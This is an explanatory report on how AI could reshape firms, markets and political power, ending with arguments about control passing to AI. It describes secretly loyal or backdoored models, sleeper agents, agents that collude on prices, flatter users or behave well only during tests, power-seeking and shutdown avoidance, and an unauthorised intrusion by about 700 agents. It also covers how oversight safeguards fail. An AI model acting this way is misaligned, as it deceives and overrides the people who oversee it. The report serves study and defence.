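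Steering AI towards helping workers rather than replacing them could keep pay rising for longer, but employers still save money whenever AI can do a job for less. Shared ownership is easier to set up while most people still have jobs, because a government can then buy shares for a public fund with ordinary tax revenue. If it waited until wages had collapsed, it would have to take the money or the shares from the owners.

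## How firms and markets could be reorganised

Most of the gains from AI would reach their owners through firms. AI could change how large those firms grow, what they do themselves and what they buy from others.

### Why one firm does not do everything

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when people could buy every service they need from one another. He answered that using a market has costs. A buyer has to find suppliers, compare prices, negotiate a contract and check the work, whereas a manager can tell an employee what to do. He also argued that managing gets harder as a firm grows, which is why one giant firm doesn't do everything. A firm stops expanding when doing one more job itself would cost as much as buying it.

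Suppose a bicycle maker can produce saddles for $50 each. A supplier charges $42, but finding and supervising the supplier adds $12, so the company makes its own. If AI cuts the $12 to $2, buying becomes cheaper and the saddle workshop closes. If AI also cuts the cost of making a saddle to $40, the workshop stays open. Coase's theory doesn't predict whether AI will make firms bigger or smaller, because AI can lower both the cost of using markets and the cost of managing work within a firm.

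Friedrich Hayek gave another reason for spreading decisions out. In 1945 he argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because much of the necessary knowledge is local, short-lived or hard to put into words. A shipping agent, for example, knows which ships will sail half empty this week. Prices let people respond to such knowledge without anyone having to gather it in one place. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it, even if they never hear about the mine. The head office of a large company has the same difficulty as Hayek's planner, on a smaller scale.

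### What limits the size of a firm

In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), Imas, Koh and Legg of Google DeepMind model how AI could change the limit on firm size. They separate two abilities that most tests of AI mix together or ignore. Competence is skill at the work, and it determines how much each worker produces in a firm of a given size. Coordination is the ability to work well with others, and it determines how large a firm can grow before output per worker starts to fall. Larger firms can divide work more finely, but their employees spend more time in meetings and lose more information each time they hand work over.

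In the simplest version of the model, output per worker is highest when the number of workers is:

m* = φ ÷ (1 − y) − 1

Here y is the workers' average coordination, and φ (phi) measures the gains from dividing up the work. With φ at 1.75, the best sizes are:

| Coordination (y) | Best number of workers |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

If every worker became twice as competent, firms of every size would produce twice as much, but the best size would stay the same because the formula for it does not include competence.

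In the formula used by Imas and colleagues, people's coordination stays below one because they have limited attention, know things they can't easily explain and pursue their own careers. Copies of an AI system could pass on everything they know about a task and share a single aim, so their coordination might exceed one. Larger AI firms would then always produce more per worker than smaller ones. The researchers admit that the formula is somewhat ad hoc, so the exact sizes matter less than the existence of a threshold.

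### An economy of 14 workers

The paper's main example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. Both score 0.75 for coordination. The coordinators score 1 at each task but 0.97 for coordination. Every firm needs both coding and writing, so a coder working alone has an overall competence of 1.8, while a balanced team has 5. An AI that scored 3 at both tasks would be more competent than any of these people individually but less competent than a balanced team of them.

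Firms can rent any number of copies of an AI system for 1 each. They sell to a large market, which can absorb almost unlimited output, and to a small niche market. Anyone who does not take a job gets 0.25 from other activities.

| AI available | Specialists' pay | Coordinators' pay | Specialists employed | Coordinators employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.15 | 2.41 | 12 | 2 |
| Matches the average person working alone | 2.90 | 1.30 | 12 | 2 |
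| Better than everyone at both tasks | 0.39 | 0.48 | 12 | 2 |
| Average at tasks, coordination above one | 0.41 | 0.25 | 12 | about 1 |
| Better than everyone at both tasks, coordination above one | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 | 0 |

The second row shows how pay can fall before anyone loses a job. Without AI, 14 people cannot meet demand in the large market, and buyers pay 0.30 per unit. Once firms can add AI copies, competition pushes the price down to the cost of AI production, about 0.20. A specialist produces roughly as much as before, but her output sells for a third less. Her pay drops by 30% to 2.90, but she keeps working because she would get only 0.25 by leaving.

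When AI becomes much better at the tasks, specialists lose about nine-tenths of their original pay. Coordinators then earn more than specialists, because each can raise the output of many highly productive AI copies. AI firms still have only about seven copies each.

Better coordination lets one giant AI firm take over the large market, even if AI is only average at the tasks. This happens once the level of coordination exceeds one, and about half of the coordinators' work disappears. Specialists survive in the niche market, which is too small for a giant firm to use its full advantage.

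Imas and colleagues call the last case ASI, but they model only AI that has just passed these thresholds. At that point, the specialists' jobs are already precarious. By the paper's figures, a 10% fall in the price of computing would eliminate them, and the price has recently fallen much faster than that.

Job losses can be gradual or sudden. In a variant where people could get 1 instead of 0.25 outside these firms, a mixed firm replaces its specialists a few at a time as AI's task skills rise from 3 to about 3.3. In another variant, where only AI coordination improves, all 12 specialists keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85. AI-only firms then undercut the human firms, and all 12 specialists lose their jobs at once. No one could see this coming from employment figures, although pay would already have fallen slightly.

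Imas and colleagues stress that these are scenarios, not forecasts. Regulation, rivalry between AI suppliers and shortages of computing power could all keep a giant firm from forming.

### How well AI teams coordinate today

Current AI appears to be well below the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite Toby Ord's estimates of 0.48 to 0.68 for the coordination figure, so doubling the number of AI agents on a task raises output by about 40 to 60%. The estimates leave out the value of finishing sooner, which is often the main reason to use many agents. Imas and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Mert Cemri and others in which teams of agents failed on 41 to 87% of tasks, but those systems are now old.

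Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested newer models in settings where each agent works for a different person. In one, researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on behalf of everyone achieved 64% of the best possible value. When each researcher had a separate agent, the group achieved 30% if the agents could message one another and 7% if they could not. Larger groups did worse, and the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to 16.

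Another test had personal assistants arrange shared meals and trips. One user made a special request, such as eating early because of medication.

The other agents almost always passed this request to the agent placing the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent confirmed the order before the message reached it. When Paliskara and colleagues blocked the checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of previously failed attempts with Opus 5 succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran the attempts without this change. In a simulated clinic, better instructions raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for a single agent.

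Teams of AI agents that share one goal have a different weakness. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could meet both targets, because catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 of the 100 test patients, at an average cost of at least $1,445.

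With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a team of one manager and eight coders had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for two weaker ones. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so better models don't reliably make safer teams. The teams may have been able to detect more sepsis cases than they caught, because the task forced them to choose between safety and cost.

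Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents kept to their own part of the program, seldom checked the whole, and often ignored the problems they noticed or passed them on. Group chats and reviews of each other's work did not reliably help. Teams matched single agents when the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements and put one coder in charge of meeting them.

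Coordination therefore depends partly on how people organise the agents, and companies could improve it without waiting for better models. Agents that work together poorly on assigned jobs may still coordinate well on other things. In July 2026, during a security test, about 700 of OpenAI's agents coordinated an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Local knowledge and central ownership

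Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case by turning local knowledge into data that a head office can own and by letting the head office process far more of that data. A shopkeeper used to know better than an executive at head office what the regular customers liked, but the executive can now look it up in the sales records.

Their model has two local managers, who could be running cafés, and a headquarters. Each manager can put in effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. A manager who owns her café has more reason to do this, because she could leave the chain and keep the café. Central ownership nonetheless produces more value in total if:

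λ > 1 + 3α

λ (lambda) is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of only hers. α (alpha) is the share of the value of that effort, without the other café, that she could still produce on her own.

The condition comes from comparing the manager's rewards under each form of ownership. V is the value of her extra effort when she works with headquarters and only her own café. If headquarters owns both cafés, the relevant part of her reward is λV ÷ 6. If she owns hers, it is V ÷ 6 + αV ÷ 2, where the second term reflects what she could earn alone. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive when λ is greater than 1 + 3α. It always gives headquarters a stronger incentive. If her café would be worthless outside the chain, α is zero and any gain from coordination favours central ownership. If α is 0.5, coordination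 has to make her effort more than 2.5 times as valuable. Central ownership can still be better when the condition fails, for example if headquarters' own effort matters a lot.

Hayek's objection holds as long as the manager's knowledge stays in her head. Headquarters then can't run the café without her, so taking ownership away from her weakens her incentive and gains nothing. AI that learns what she knows lets headquarters run the café without her.

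It can also remove the limit on how much information headquarters can process. In a version of the model with 100 similar cafés and α at 0.5, λ has to exceed about 15 if headquarters can process information from only ten cafés, but only about 1.5 if it can process information from all 100.

The condition concerns total value, not who receives it. Once headquarters has copied a manager's knowledge, she has less to bargain with and less reason to learn anything new.

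Some companies centralised decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Retail has also become more concentrated, with the four largest American retailers' share of sales growing from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40% now. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite studies that link rising concentration to spending on information technology, but this is only indirect evidence about AI. National figures can also be misleading, since a chain that opens a shop in a new town may increase both its national share and the choice there.

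Several forces favour local control:

- People on the spot still notice things that sensors miss, and they often handle rare cases better than AI trained mostly on common ones.
- Signals take time to travel, so a rover on Mars or a drone in combat may have to act alone.
- Competition law, privacy rules and professional licences can prevent a company from centralising decisions even where it would be cheaper.
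- People may want a human judge or doctor to decide.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the first two to matter less as AI improves. But knowledge can also spread beyond the firm. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs point out in *Transformative AI and Firms* that an AI model's unspoken know-how is stored in its weights, which are easy to copy. If anyone can rent the same expertise as a large company, a founder with no employees could compete with that company, but so could everyone else. Imas and colleagues cite research showing that startups built around AI already employ about a quarter fewer people than comparable startups.

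Hayek later described competition as a way of discovering facts that nobody knew before, such as whether customers will like a new kind of café. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model does not address this argument. A headquarters that owns all existing knowledge still has to try new ideas, and it may try fewer than a hundred independent owners would.

### Markets of personal agents

AI could also make markets easier to use. Coase thought firms existed to avoid the costs of finding trading partners, negotiating and making contracts in a market. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe AI agents that do this work for their users. They expect such agents to spread first where people already pay someone to help them, such as when buying a house, or where large websites match strangers, such as for freelance work. A family might buy a home once a decade from a seller whose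 estate agent handles sales every week. An AI agent with experience of millions of sales could make up for the family's inexperience.

Companies have begun to sell early versions of personal AI agents. In December 2026 OpenAI opened its agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month, Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts that the user connects. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts with Meta's agent, Muse, in its first month and a half, though this figure doesn't show how many people trust Muse with their money.

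AI agents need to know what their users want, which is harder to learn for some decisions than others. Someone selling a house mostly cares about the price and how long the sale takes. A buyer may also care about schools, noise, the commute and dozens of other things, many of them hard to put into words. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, warn that if many agents misjudge their users in the same way, prices will stop reflecting what people want. Markets would then lose the advantage Hayek valued most, which is that prices convey knowledge spread across many people.

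Better negotiators don't always produce better deals. Suppose a car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and $8,000 to its owner, so a sale would create $2,000 of value. If each side tells its AI agent to accept no less than $1,500 of that, the sale fails and both lose. People can commit an AI agent to a tough position more firmly than a human one, so Hadfield and Koh worry about a race in which everyone chooses tougher agents and fewer deals succeed.

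### When reorganisation does harm

Even the giant AI firm in the 14-worker economy makes no profit, because Imas and colleagues assume that a rival would replace it if it charged more than its costs. Customers therefore get the full benefit of its size. Monopoly becomes a danger when rivals cannot enter, perhaps because one company controls the best model or most of the chips. Suppose AI cuts the cost of a legal service from $100 to $10, and the only provider charges $90. Customers pay $10 less than before, but $80 more than they would if other companies could compete. The owners could also use their profits to gain political influence.

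Personal agents could weaken monopolies by comparing every seller, but they could also create new monopolies. A shopping website might block outside agents and offer only its own. Shahidi and colleagues expect the market for agents to become as concentrated as the market for AI models if agent companies need to build their own models to succeed.

Agents can also keep prices high without anyone planning it. Hadfield and Koh cite laboratory experiments in which pricing algorithms learned to charge above competitive prices, and a study that found similar behaviour among German petrol stations. One explanation is that the algorithms stop trying lower prices too early. Competition law usually targets agreements between companies, and there may be no agreement in these cases. A supplier could also sell the same agent to competing shops because it is good at keeping prices high.

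Markets can become congested when communication takes little effort. If 1,000 job seekers each apply for ten of 100 vacancies, every employer gets about 100 applications. If AI agents apply for all 100 on their behalf, every employer gets 1,000. Employers could use AI to read them all, or a central system could match people to jobs from ranked lists, as one already does for new doctors in American hospitals. Shahidi and colleagues think agents could make such systems practical in many more markets, because they can easily work out a user's ranking.

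Too many similar agents may also choose the same option. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs if they spread their requests well. Groups using a model called Sol completed six on average. The average rose to 7.25 when the researchers gave each agent a different number, which gave otherwise identical agents a reason to choose differently. It fell to about five when all nine agents received the same number. Different numbers did not help another model, Haiku, whose agents all chose the same option every time.

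Many agents can also make the same mistake at once. Hadfield and Koh give the example of the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped about $1 trillion off the value of American shares within minutes. Prices soon recovered, but a hospital or a power grid might not recover as easily if thousands of agents made the same error.

If a user tells an AI agent to make a million dollars online and it breaks a contract in a way that neither the user nor the developer foresaw, a court may be reluctant to hold either responsible. Hadfield and Koh discuss two remedies. Governments could require every agent that signs contracts to be registered to a person or company that answers for all its actions, though users may not be able to control those actions. Or the law could treat agents as it treats corporations, with assets of their own that a court can seize, though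 an owner could then limit the damages by giving the agent few assets.

Managers can put one agent in charge of safety, as in the sepsis experiment, but nobody has that authority over agents that meet in an open market. A single company could avoid many of the failures in *Worse Together* if it acted for all the customers, but they would then depend on it to decide whose request comes first.

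## How a small group could gain lasting political power

A company can dominate a market without governing anyone, but ruling a country takes soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician, as chancellor. The elected government fled, but Kapp gave up after four days because workers across Germany went on strike, civil servants ignored his orders, and the central bank would not pay him any money.

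If AI could do these people's jobs, their refusal would matter much less.

### How many supporters a ruler needs

Selectorate theory describes a political system by the sizes of two groups. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues define the selectorate (S) as everyone who has an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition (W) is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In an honest election between two candidates, W is about half of the voters. In a dictatorship that holds sham elections, S may be millions of people while W is a few hundred generals and officials.

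A leader can reward supporters with private goods, such as cash and jobs, or with public goods that benefit everyone, such as courts and clean water. Suppose a leader has $1 billion a year to spend, which would pay for hospitals worth $500 a year to each citizen.

| Supporters the ruler needs | Cash for each supporter | What supporters prefer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1 million | Cash |
| 100,000 | $10,000 | Cash |
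| 2 million | $500 | Either |
| 10 million | $100 | Hospitals |

A selfish ruler who needs ten million supporters will therefore build the hospitals.

Supporters are also more loyal when they are easy to replace. Suppose a ruler needs the support of 1,000 people from a selectorate of 100,000. If one of them helps a rival win, and the rival picks 1,000 supporters at random, that person has only about a 1% chance of being picked. Staying loyal is safer, so the ruler can keep much of the billion.

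AI that did the work of police and officials would reduce the number of people whose support a ruler needs to stay in power. A ruler who once needed 100,000 police and officials might need only the 1,000 people who run the AI systems, and would have less reason to spend money on anyone else. Those 1,000 people could still bargain hard if nobody else knew how to do their job.

*Power Tool or Dull Blade?* criticises the use of this theory for autocracies. It is hard to say who belongs to either group when no real rules govern the choice of a leader, and the article finds that flawed measurements of the groups' sizes cast doubt on the theory's results about how long rulers stay in power. The theory is therefore more useful for explaining what a ruler gains by needing fewer people than for predicting how long a particular ruler will last.

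### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, examines how a few people could use AI to take over a country, even an established democracy. Much of its argument is that AI could replace people who might refuse to help. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Robots trained to obey their commander would not have refused. A president could likewise replace reluctant officials with AI that carries out any instruction.

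The loyalty could also be secret. A company executive, or an engineer with enough access, might train a model to serve one person while it appeared to serve every customer. If the army and ministries then adopted that model, they would be using AI agents loyal to that person. AI that helps to build its successors could pass the loyalty on to them. Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that a simpler kind of hidden behaviour is possible. They trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour.

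Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the strongest systems. Suppose a company's unreleased model is far better than any other at strategy, hacking and weapons design. The handful of executives who can use it would be much better equipped than the police, judges and journalists who might have to stop them.

AI company executives would still lack an army, and a head of state might lack the best AI, so they could restrain each other. They could also make a deal to work together.

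Replacing people with AI also makes a plot easier to hide. If each of 50 recruits independently has a 5% chance of exposing it, the plot has about an 8% chance of staying secret. With five recruits, the chance is about 77%.

AI could also make the resulting regime last longer. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two-thirds of them, and popular uprisings about a tenth. A ruler whose guards and officials were machines would have far fewer insiders to fear. When a dictator dies, the successor often has to win over the army again, but loyal AI could enforce a succession plan.

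The evidence for these dangers is uneven. Researchers have built models with hidden behaviour, but nobody has run a ministry or an army with AI alone, and today's agents still coordinate poorly. The danger from AI workforces loyal to a small group grows as governments replace people with AI, so a country that still relies on human soldiers is much harder to seize.

### Income that does not depend on taxpayers

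Workers and taxpayers can put pressure on a government because it needs their money. A general strike cuts tax revenue, but it may barely reduce the income from an oil field that a few thousand people operate.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2010) add the threat of revolution to selectorate theory in *Leader Survival, Revolutions, and the Nature of Government Finance*. A leader who fears an uprising can offer the public better services, or can restrict assembly and the press to make it harder for opponents to organise. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, they find that the choice depends partly on where the government's money comes from. Governments with income that needs little labour, such as oil revenue, tend to restrict freedoms, while those that rely on taxpayers tend to offer more services and political rights.

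Political scientists disagree about whether natural resources cause autocracy. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) argues there is robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable. But comparing oil states with other countries can mislead, because some oil states were autocratic before they found oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, was already a monarchy. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) instead followed each country over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no sign that growing resource wealth made countries less democratic.

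Andersen and Ross replied that the pattern changed in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil. After governments nationalised the industry and took the profit themselves, oil wealth did make transitions to democracy less likely. If they are right, AI revenue, which now goes mostly to companies, would be most dangerous if it went to the people who control the police.

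### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply this reasoning to AI in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays. Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. AI and robots do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people.
2. Governments and companies then get their income from AI rather than from people's work.
3. They invest in people mainly because people bring in money or can threaten their hold on power.
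4. AI removes both reasons. People earn little, and surveillance and armed drones make revolt hopeless.
5. Governments and companies stop paying for schools, wages and welfare, and any that continue fall behind their competitors.

The argument can still hold even if customers always want some human workers. Parents may prefer human teachers, but those teachers would still depend on whoever funds the schools.

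Some historical evidence supports the third step. Bronze was scarce, so small elites of chariot-riding warriors dominated the battlefield. Iron was common enough to equip mass armies, and power then spread more widely. In a modern comparison, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had oil and gas income of slightly over $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014, and each spent decades under a single autocrat. According to figures quoted in *The Intelligence Curse*, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman between 1971 and 2010, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists who made the comparison, attribute the generosity of rulers like Oman's largely to credible threats of revolt. AI that prevented revolts would remove that motive.

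State pensions are evidence against a purely economic version of the argument. Democracies spend large sums on people who will never work again, partly because those people vote. The curse therefore depends on whether voters can still remove a government after labour has lost its value. Drago and Laine accept that political institutions matter. Norway was a stable democracy with a capable bureaucracy before it found oil, and its public investment fund now holds over $300,000 for each citizen.

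One suggestion is to watch where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. A rise in the corporate share towards these oil figures would be a warning, but not proof that a small group was gaining power, since Norway is still a democracy.

The best case in The Intelligence Curse's *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition* is a society like Norway, but much richer and more unequal. Everyone would live well, but nobody could rise through talent or work, because anyone with capital could buy better labour from AI. People's standing would depend on what their families owned when AI took over the work.

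### Carvalho's worst case

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes how AGI could undo democratic institutions even if nobody plans a coup. In his worst case, which he describes in words rather than equations, three processes reinforce one another.

The process begins when governments exempt AI companies from ordinary rules because they fear falling behind foreign rivals and need economic growth to pay for pensions and healthcare. Officials fund a few favoured companies and guard their models against theft, until the industry merges with the security services. Cheap capital and light regulation let these companies buy up their suppliers and customers. They can also raise prices for firms that have replaced their staff with AI and cannot switch back. Eventually, they can coerce a firm or an entire country by threatening to cut off its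 AI.

This premise is weaker if powerful AI is cheap to build. Carvalho points to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that reportedly spent $5.58 million training a model that matched the leading American ones in late 2024. Even if models are cheap, the companies that build the most popular services on top of them might still make large profits, as Google and Amazon did with the internet.

The next premise does not depend on a monopoly. Carvalho draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argued that European elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century to prevent revolution. Elites also needed healthy, educated workers for factories. With robots in the factories and AI monitoring dissent, elites would no longer face either pressure. Carvalho cites research on Chinese local governments that bought facial-recognition systems after protests and had less unrest afterwards.

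In the extreme version, a rich family converts its car factory to make robots that grow its food and clean its house. The family sells nothing, so the government has no sales, wages or profits to tax. Few families could make their own chips and medicines, though, and a government could still tax the family's land. Elites also compete with one another, and a losing faction might offer ordinary people more rights in return for their support. Carvalho acknowledges that citizens may have to rely on such rivalries.

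People's skills decline in the last part of the scenario. Suppose an AI program improves from beating half of all programmers to beating 85%. Students may decide that programming is no longer worth learning. The same program could then beat 95% of the next generation without getting any better. The opposite has happened in the board game Go, where players improved by studying AI's moves. But people play Go for its own sake, and that might not be enough reason for many people to study accounting.

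Carvalho expects no growth boom in this scenario, which makes it harsher than the intelligence curse. After a boom, people would still depend on their rulers' generosity, but replacing their lost pay would take so little of the country's output that even mildly generous rulers could afford it. In a stagnant economy, supporting them would be a real sacrifice for the rulers.

### Whether anyone could stop a takeover in time

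AI companies depend on investors, data-centre owners and chip-makers, any of whom could withdraw if a company's leaders seemed to be preparing to seize power. Carvalho reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes 92% of the world's most advanced processors. But if an AI company's advantage lasted only months, the company could act with the chips it already had, and withholding new ones would not stop it. The owner of its data centre could still shut the centre down. Over several years, the company would need new chips, so its suppliers would have more chances to intervene, but it would also have more time to buy them out or build its own factories. Investors are a weaker check on a president, who may be able to order a company to cooperate.

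Competing models and published weights give more people access to advanced AI. A newspaper or opposition party whose AI is a few months behind the best could still expose forged evidence and protect its own computers. That would be a strong defence while AI improves slowly. If AI greatly sped up its own development, a model only six months old might be useless against the newest one. Even with the same model, a citizen running one copy on a laptop cannot match a government that runs a million copies and commands an army.

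On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Enough lawmakers got inside to vote the decree down within three hours, and Yoon withdrew it before dawn. When the Constitutional Court removed him four months later, it said the vote had been possible because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. Machines that fully obeyed the same orders could have sealed the building before lawmakers voted.

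Elections do little to check an advantage that lasts only months, because none may be held in that time. If the advantage lasts for years, there will be several elections, but the government can use that time to weaken the institutions that make votes count. In Venezuela, for example, the opposition won control of parliament in 2015, but the government had already filled the supreme court with loyalists, who blocked parliament's laws.

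A lead of months is most dangerous in a country that has already automated its army or police, because the plotters would not have to build their own force. A lead of years could also threaten a country that has not done so, but opponents would have longer to notice and organise.

### How AI could strengthen democracy

AI could also make power harder to seize by helping citizens reach agreement, recognise false claims and check what officials do. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues had small groups in Britain discuss divisive political questions. An AI system drafted a statement from each group's written opinions, then revised it in response to criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The mediators were not professionals, so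 the comparison does not show that AI is better than a skilled mediator.

Conversations with AI can also correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found in 2024 that a short exchange with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But a ruler could use the same persuasive ability to mislead people. In experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that the methods that made models most persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

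Oversight may benefit most from cheap AI labour. From 2003, Brazil's government chose towns by lottery and audited how they had spent federal money. The economists Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found that mayors whom the audits exposed as corrupt were less likely to win re-election, especially where local radio could spread the news. Human auditors could visit only a small share of towns in each round, but AI could read every town's invoices. Voters would still need a free press to report the findings and an honest election in which to respond.

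None of these experiments tested whether AI helps a democracy resist a leader determined to stay in power. Carvalho notes that AI could make a government better at achieving its aims while making those aims serve fewer people.

### Safeguards against domination

A tax office that uses AI to catch evaders has greater capacity. If the president can secretly order it to investigate only opposition donors, it has become an instrument of domination, even though the software is the same. The difference lies in who can give orders, who can see them, and whether anybody can refuse them or remove the person in charge. Several safeguards follow, many of them close to what Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend:

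- AI in the army, police and civil service should follow the law rather than one person, and refuse clearly illegal orders. Buying it from several developers would stop one hidden loyalty from spreading everywhere.
- No single person should be able to change how a widely used model behaves. Changes should need several people's approval and leave a record that outsiders can inspect.
- Independent auditors should look for hidden loyalties. In an exercise that Marks and colleagues described in 2025, three of four teams found an objective that other researchers had hidden in a model. The team that failed had no access to its internals or training data.
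- Developers should disclose what their unreleased models can do, and parliaments, courts and opposition parties should have AI about as capable as the executive's.
- Human soldiers and officials should keep enough essential posts that their refusal could still stop an illegal order, even if machines would be cheaper.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends limiting control over AI itself by spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries. Carvalho wants competition authorities to measure how much of the economy one person controls, as well as each company's market share. For example, suppose an investor owns 51% of a $100 billion company. That company owns 51% of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and each of those owns 51% of ten companies worth $1 billion each. The investor controls companies worth $300 billion in total but is entitled to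 only about 30% of their profits. Carvalho also proposes choosing some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose its council, so that wealthy donors cannot select them all. Randomly chosen legislators may have less expertise, but they could get expert advice from AI.

These safeguards can fail if the group they are meant to restrain can rewrite them. AI that follows the law will enforce bad laws too, so a party that wins one election could change the law and then use AI to enforce it. Constitutional limits that take several elections to change would make this harder. Countries would find such limits easier to adopt before anyone knows who will control the strongest AI, and while workers can still strike.

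An AI system that can refuse a president's illegal order might also refuse a legal one by mistake. Somebody must then be able to correct the system without gaining the power to make it obey every order.

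## How control could pass from people to AI systems

People can correct an AI system only if they notice its mistakes and can still overrule it. They could lose that ability suddenly, if a misaligned system gained enough resources to resist them, or gradually, if they handed over one decision after another until they could no longer take those decisions back. Either could happen without people plotting to seize power.

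### The argument for a sudden takeover

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets out the usual case for expecting a takeover before disputing its conclusion. Simplified, it has four steps:

1. Companies build capable AI systems that pursue goals, because such systems are useful.
2. Gaining resources and avoiding shutdown would help with many different goals.
3. Training may give a system goals that its developers did not intend.
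4. People fail to notice or correct this before the system becomes too powerful to stop.

None of these steps requires the system to hate people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also rejects the common belief that a misaligned AI must be conscious to be dangerous.

Giving a capable system an aim takes less work than spelling out every action. Thompson compares this to a driver who asks a mechanic to fix an odd noise without saying how. However, a system can work towards a goal during one job without having any goal that lasts beyond it. Companies could build AI that finishes a job and stops, but they also have a commercial reason to build agents that run a project for months. Those agents would come closer to having the lasting goals on which the argument depends.

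The claim about power is known as instrumental convergence. A robot that has to keep a factory clean can't do that if it is switched off, and it could clean better with more equipment. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this claim for idealised agents that always choose the best strategy, as Rost (2026) notes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, but real AI systems don't always do so. Sienicki and Sienicki object that the value of power depends on the system and its constraints, so a capable AI need not seek it. Suppose taking over a company would be worth 100 to an AI agent, doing its assigned job 60, and getting caught 0. The agent gains from trying to take over only if its chance of success is above 60%. That is reassuring about weak systems, but the same agent might behave well for years and then stop once it became capable enough to succeed.

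Training can go wrong when developers reward the wrong thing, as when they train an assistant on users' ratings and it learns to flatter. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to play a game in which a coin always lay at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the right end. The main reason to doubt that such errors will lead to disaster is that today's language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing, mostly do what people mean. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub, considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones.

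People may be unable to judge AI work that exceeds their own abilities, and a system with unintended goals would have a reason to behave well during tests. But developers can combine several safeguards, such as restricted access and monitoring by other AI systems. If three independent safeguards each caught 80% of dangerous actions, only 0.8% would get past all three. If the safeguards shared the same weakness, as many as 20% could. Much of the disagreement about oversight is over whether safeguards would fail together.

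In 2023, Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence for the argument that power-seeking AI poses an existential risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that she found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that there is none. Researchers have since learned much more about unintended AI behaviour, but not enough to settle the question.

### Alignment evidence from 2026

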